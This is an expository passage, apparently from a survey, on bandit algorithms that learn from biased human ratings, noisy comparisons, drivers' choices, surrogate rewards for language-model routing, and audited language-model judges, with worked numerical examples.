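For comparisons they use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which a person prefers arm 1 to arm 2 with probability

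exp(r_1)/(exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)).

With suitable data, suboptimality then falls as 1/√n. But this version of the model contains no bias, which gives comparisons an advantage from the start. In the biased version, h(r_1) and h(r_2) replace r_1 and r_2, as if people compared the ratings they would have given. With h(r) = r², distinguishing arms with rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 takes about 11 times as many comparisons as it would without bias.

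When both kinds of feedback carry this bias, comparisons have no advantage. For two arms and ratings whose noise has variance σ², Ji, Wang and colleagues state that the number of ratings needed is less than σ²/4 times the number of comparisons. A direct calculation for Gaussian noise and a small difference g between h(r_1) and h(r_2) gives a ratio of about σ² instead:

- With N ratings split equally between the arms, the difference between the averages has mean g and standard deviation 2σ/√N.
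- With N comparisons, the fraction that favour the better arm exceeds one half by about g/4, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N).

The signal is g√N/(2σ) standard deviations for ratings and g√N/2 for comparisons. The bias reduces g equally in both, so the ratio of the two signals depends only on σ, the noise in the ratings.

Ji, Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons probably work well in practice because people are less biased when they compare than when they rate. Their theorems are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

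### When a comparison points the wrong way

Applying the same increasing function to every arm never reverses a comparison, but weights that differ between arms can. The table shows the Bradley–Terry–Luce model applied to weighted rewards for two arms with true means of 0.8 and 0.6.

| Weight of arm 1 | Weight of arm 2 | Weighted difference | Probability of preferring arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.550 |
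| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.510 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.450 |

If both arms have a weight of 0.5, arm 1 stays ahead, but four times as many comparisons are needed. If the weights differ, the majority prefers arm 2, the worse arm, once arm 1's weight is below 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times arm 2's. In the earlier example of two worlds with identical feedback, both arms have a weighted reward of 0.4 in each world, so each arm wins any comparison with probability 0.5.

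Comparisons remove any bias that a rater applies equally to every arm. Suppose two arms have true mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, and a strict rater subtracts 0.3 from every score. If that rater scores arm 1 and an unbiased rater scores arm 2, the mean scores are 0.5 and 0.6, which puts the arms in the wrong order. If the strict rater compares the two arms directly, the 0.3 cancels because it applies to both. A bias that depends on an arm's group, as in the model of Gaucher and colleagues, would not cancel between arms from different groups.

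### Evaluators who are sometimes wrong

In a dueling bandit, the learner chooses two arms in each round and sees only which one an evaluator prefers. Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025), in *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, give each evaluator an accuracy η, the probability of reporting the true winner. If arm i truly beats arm j with probability p, the evaluator reports a win for i with probability

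ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p).

Feedback from an evaluator who is right with probability η is randomised response with a flip probability of 1 − η. If the learner knows every η, it can reverse the distortion, and its regret is of order √(n log(n))/Γ, where Γ is the average of (2η − 1)². An evaluator who is right 10% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, because the learner can invert the answers. Each contributes 0.64 to the average, while an evaluator who is right 60% of the time contributes only 0.04.

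If the accuracies are unknown, the algorithm of Tang and colleagues alternates between estimating them and estimating the arms. The regret bound then has an extra term for the error in the estimated confidence intervals, and regret is guaranteed to be sublinear only if the sum of these errors grows more slowly than n. The learner also has to know something more about the accuracies or the arms, for instance that a particular evaluator is right more than half the time. Otherwise it can't tell which way to rank the arms, because replacing every η by 1 − η and every p by 1 − p reverses the ranking but leaves the feedback unchanged.

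Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) study comparisons whose total distortion is at most C. They prove that regret is at least of order √n or C, whichever is larger, even if the distortion fades.

A language model can also act as the judge. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025), the learner receives written feedback, and a language model checks which hypotheses about the task agree with it. Occasional misjudgements do no lasting harm if the checks are right on average. If their average error can be as large as e, the regret bound gains a term of order √e per round, so it grows linearly with the number of rounds, n. For e = 0.01, the added term is about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants.

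### Learning from choices

People's choices can reveal which options are good even when the learner sees neither rewards nor ratings. The main example in *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) is a navigation app. Local drivers know which roads are dangerous, and the app tracks traffic. If a driver ignores a recommendation to take an empty road, the app can infer that something is wrong with that road, without waiting for an accident.

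The advantage of route 1 over route 2 for a driver is xθ + z. The app and the drivers both know x, which describes the trip. Only drivers know θ, which describes the roads, and only the app sees the traffic z. The app sends a message, the driver chooses the route with the higher expected reward, and the app observes the choice. Regret compares these choices with those of a driver who knows everything.

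| What the app sends | Regret over n drivers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | order n |
| The route it estimates to be better | at least of order n/log²(n) |
| The same, or "on the fence" when the routes seem close | bounded by a constant |
| The exact value of z | 0 |

Simple recommendations work badly because drivers start to follow them before the app has finished learning. Let w be the width of the interval in which the app knows θ to lie. A driver deviates only on an unusual trip, with x at least of order 1/w, and the probability of such a trip falls exponentially as w shrinks. Learning stalls when w is about 1/log(n). The app then loses an amount of order w² per driver, which gives the rate in the table. (If unusual trips were more common than under the normal distribution that the paper assumes for x, learning might not stall.)

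The third message solves the problem because the driver learns from it that the traffic roughly offsets the app's estimate of xθ. The driver's choice then shows whether θ is above or below the middle of the interval, which roughly halves w. The app sends this message with probability of order w, so each halving takes about 1/w drivers and adds about w to the regret. Starting from w = 0.1, the additions are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which total 0.2, ignoring constants. In one simulation in *Deviation-Based Learning*, the extra message reduced regret by 99%.

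This result depends on drivers knowing θ exactly and interpreting the messages correctly. If they shared a mistaken belief about a road, the app would learn it too.

### Surrogate rewards with an estimated bias

A surrogate reward is a cheap prediction of the true one, often from a machine-learning model. Its bias can be large and unknown if the learner also sees true rewards. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, assume that each choice of an arm returns both, and that the learner has a stock of surrogates for other users from before the first round. They estimate an arm's true mean by

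(average true reward) − λ × (average surrogate now − average surrogate in the stock),

where λ depends on how closely surrogates and true rewards vary together. Suppose the true rewards average 0.52, the surrogates for the same users average 0.75 and those in the stock average 0.70. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.495. The current users seem to be slightly easier to please than usual, so the formula corrects for that. Adding any constant to all the surrogates changes nothing.

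If the stock of surrogates is large and their correlation with true rewards is r, the variance is multiplied by 1 − r². For r = 0.8, the learner needs 36% as many true rewards. Cheung and Lyu's method for historical data needs a limit on the bias because their learner never observes both old and new data for the same user.

*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) uses surrogate rewards for arms the learner did not choose. Each arm is a language model, and the learner sends each query to one of them. The reward is the accuracy of the answer minus a penalty for its cost. In every round, the learner sees the true reward of the chosen model and surrogates for m others. Each surrogate equals the model's true mean reward for that query, plus a fixed bias for that model and noise of at most ε.

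The algorithm estimates each bias as the running average of the surrogate minus its own prediction of the reward, and then subtracts this estimate from the surrogate. This step needs true rewards because, without them, raising all predictions for one model by 0.1 and lowering its estimated bias by 0.1 would fit the surrogates equally well. The proof also requires a minimum probability of choosing each model, which has to shrink as the horizon grows because a fixed minimum would cause linear regret.

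If a query has d features, the regret over n queries is of order

√(dKn/(m + 1)) + εK√(n/(m + 1)),

up to logarithmic factors. Four surrogates per round reduce the first term by a factor of about 2.2, but noisy surrogates can make the second term dominate. A second algorithm therefore also runs a learner that uses only true rewards, and gives more influence to whichever does better. Its regret is at most of the order of the smaller of the two bounds.

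In experiments on the benchmark RouterBench, with a small penalty for cost, the algorithm that pools surrogates with true rewards had an average reward of 0.635, below the 0.651 of a standard method without surrogates. The version with this protection reached 0.675, close to the 0.684 of a learner that saw every model's true reward. Sridhar and colleagues found that the surrogates' errors also depended on the query, although they had assumed a fixed bias.

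### Fewer true observations

True rewards are often too expensive to collect in every round. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, a language model scores every case and the learner audits only some. The learner can correct for this selection by subtracting the score from the true reward in each audited case and dividing the result by the probability that the case was audited. It counts unaudited cases as zero, averages over all cases, and adds that average to the mean score.

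Suppose the judge gives half the cases a score of 0.9, although their true mean is 0.6, and correctly gives the other half 0.3. The mean score is 0.6, but the true mean is 0.45. If the learner audits 10% of the high-scoring cases and 50% of the low-scoring ones, the average true reward of the audited cases is 0.35, which is too low. The corrected estimate is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, which equals the true mean.

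The most efficient policy audits more often where the judge's errors tend to be larger. In a test on customer-support tickets, the algorithm found the best model in all 40 trials with 90% fewer audits. Its guarantee bounds the cost of identifying the best arm, not regret. The bound contains 1/π², where π is the lowest audit probability, so the algorithm can need many more cases when audits are very rare.

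A judge may also improve as the learner uses it, for example through calibration. In *Beyond Static Bias*, Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose between a cheap judge of this kind and an expensive, accurate one. Regret is the shortfall in true mean reward, multiplied by the cost of the query. The learner must know an upper limit U(k) on the cheap judge's total error over its first k scores for an arm. It adds U(k)/k, the limit on the average error, to its margin. If U(k) = 2√k, the margin grows by 0.2 after 100 scores and by 0.1 after 400.

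A fixed rule would switch to the expensive judge once the random noise is small enough. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues first checks whether a few more cheap scores would lower the limit on the average error enough to be worthwhile. These extra scores cost no more in total than one expensive query per arm, and for some inferior arms they replace a number of expensive queries that would grow as log(n). The cheap scores alone cannot show whether U is correct, and if U is too low, the learner may rule out the best arm.
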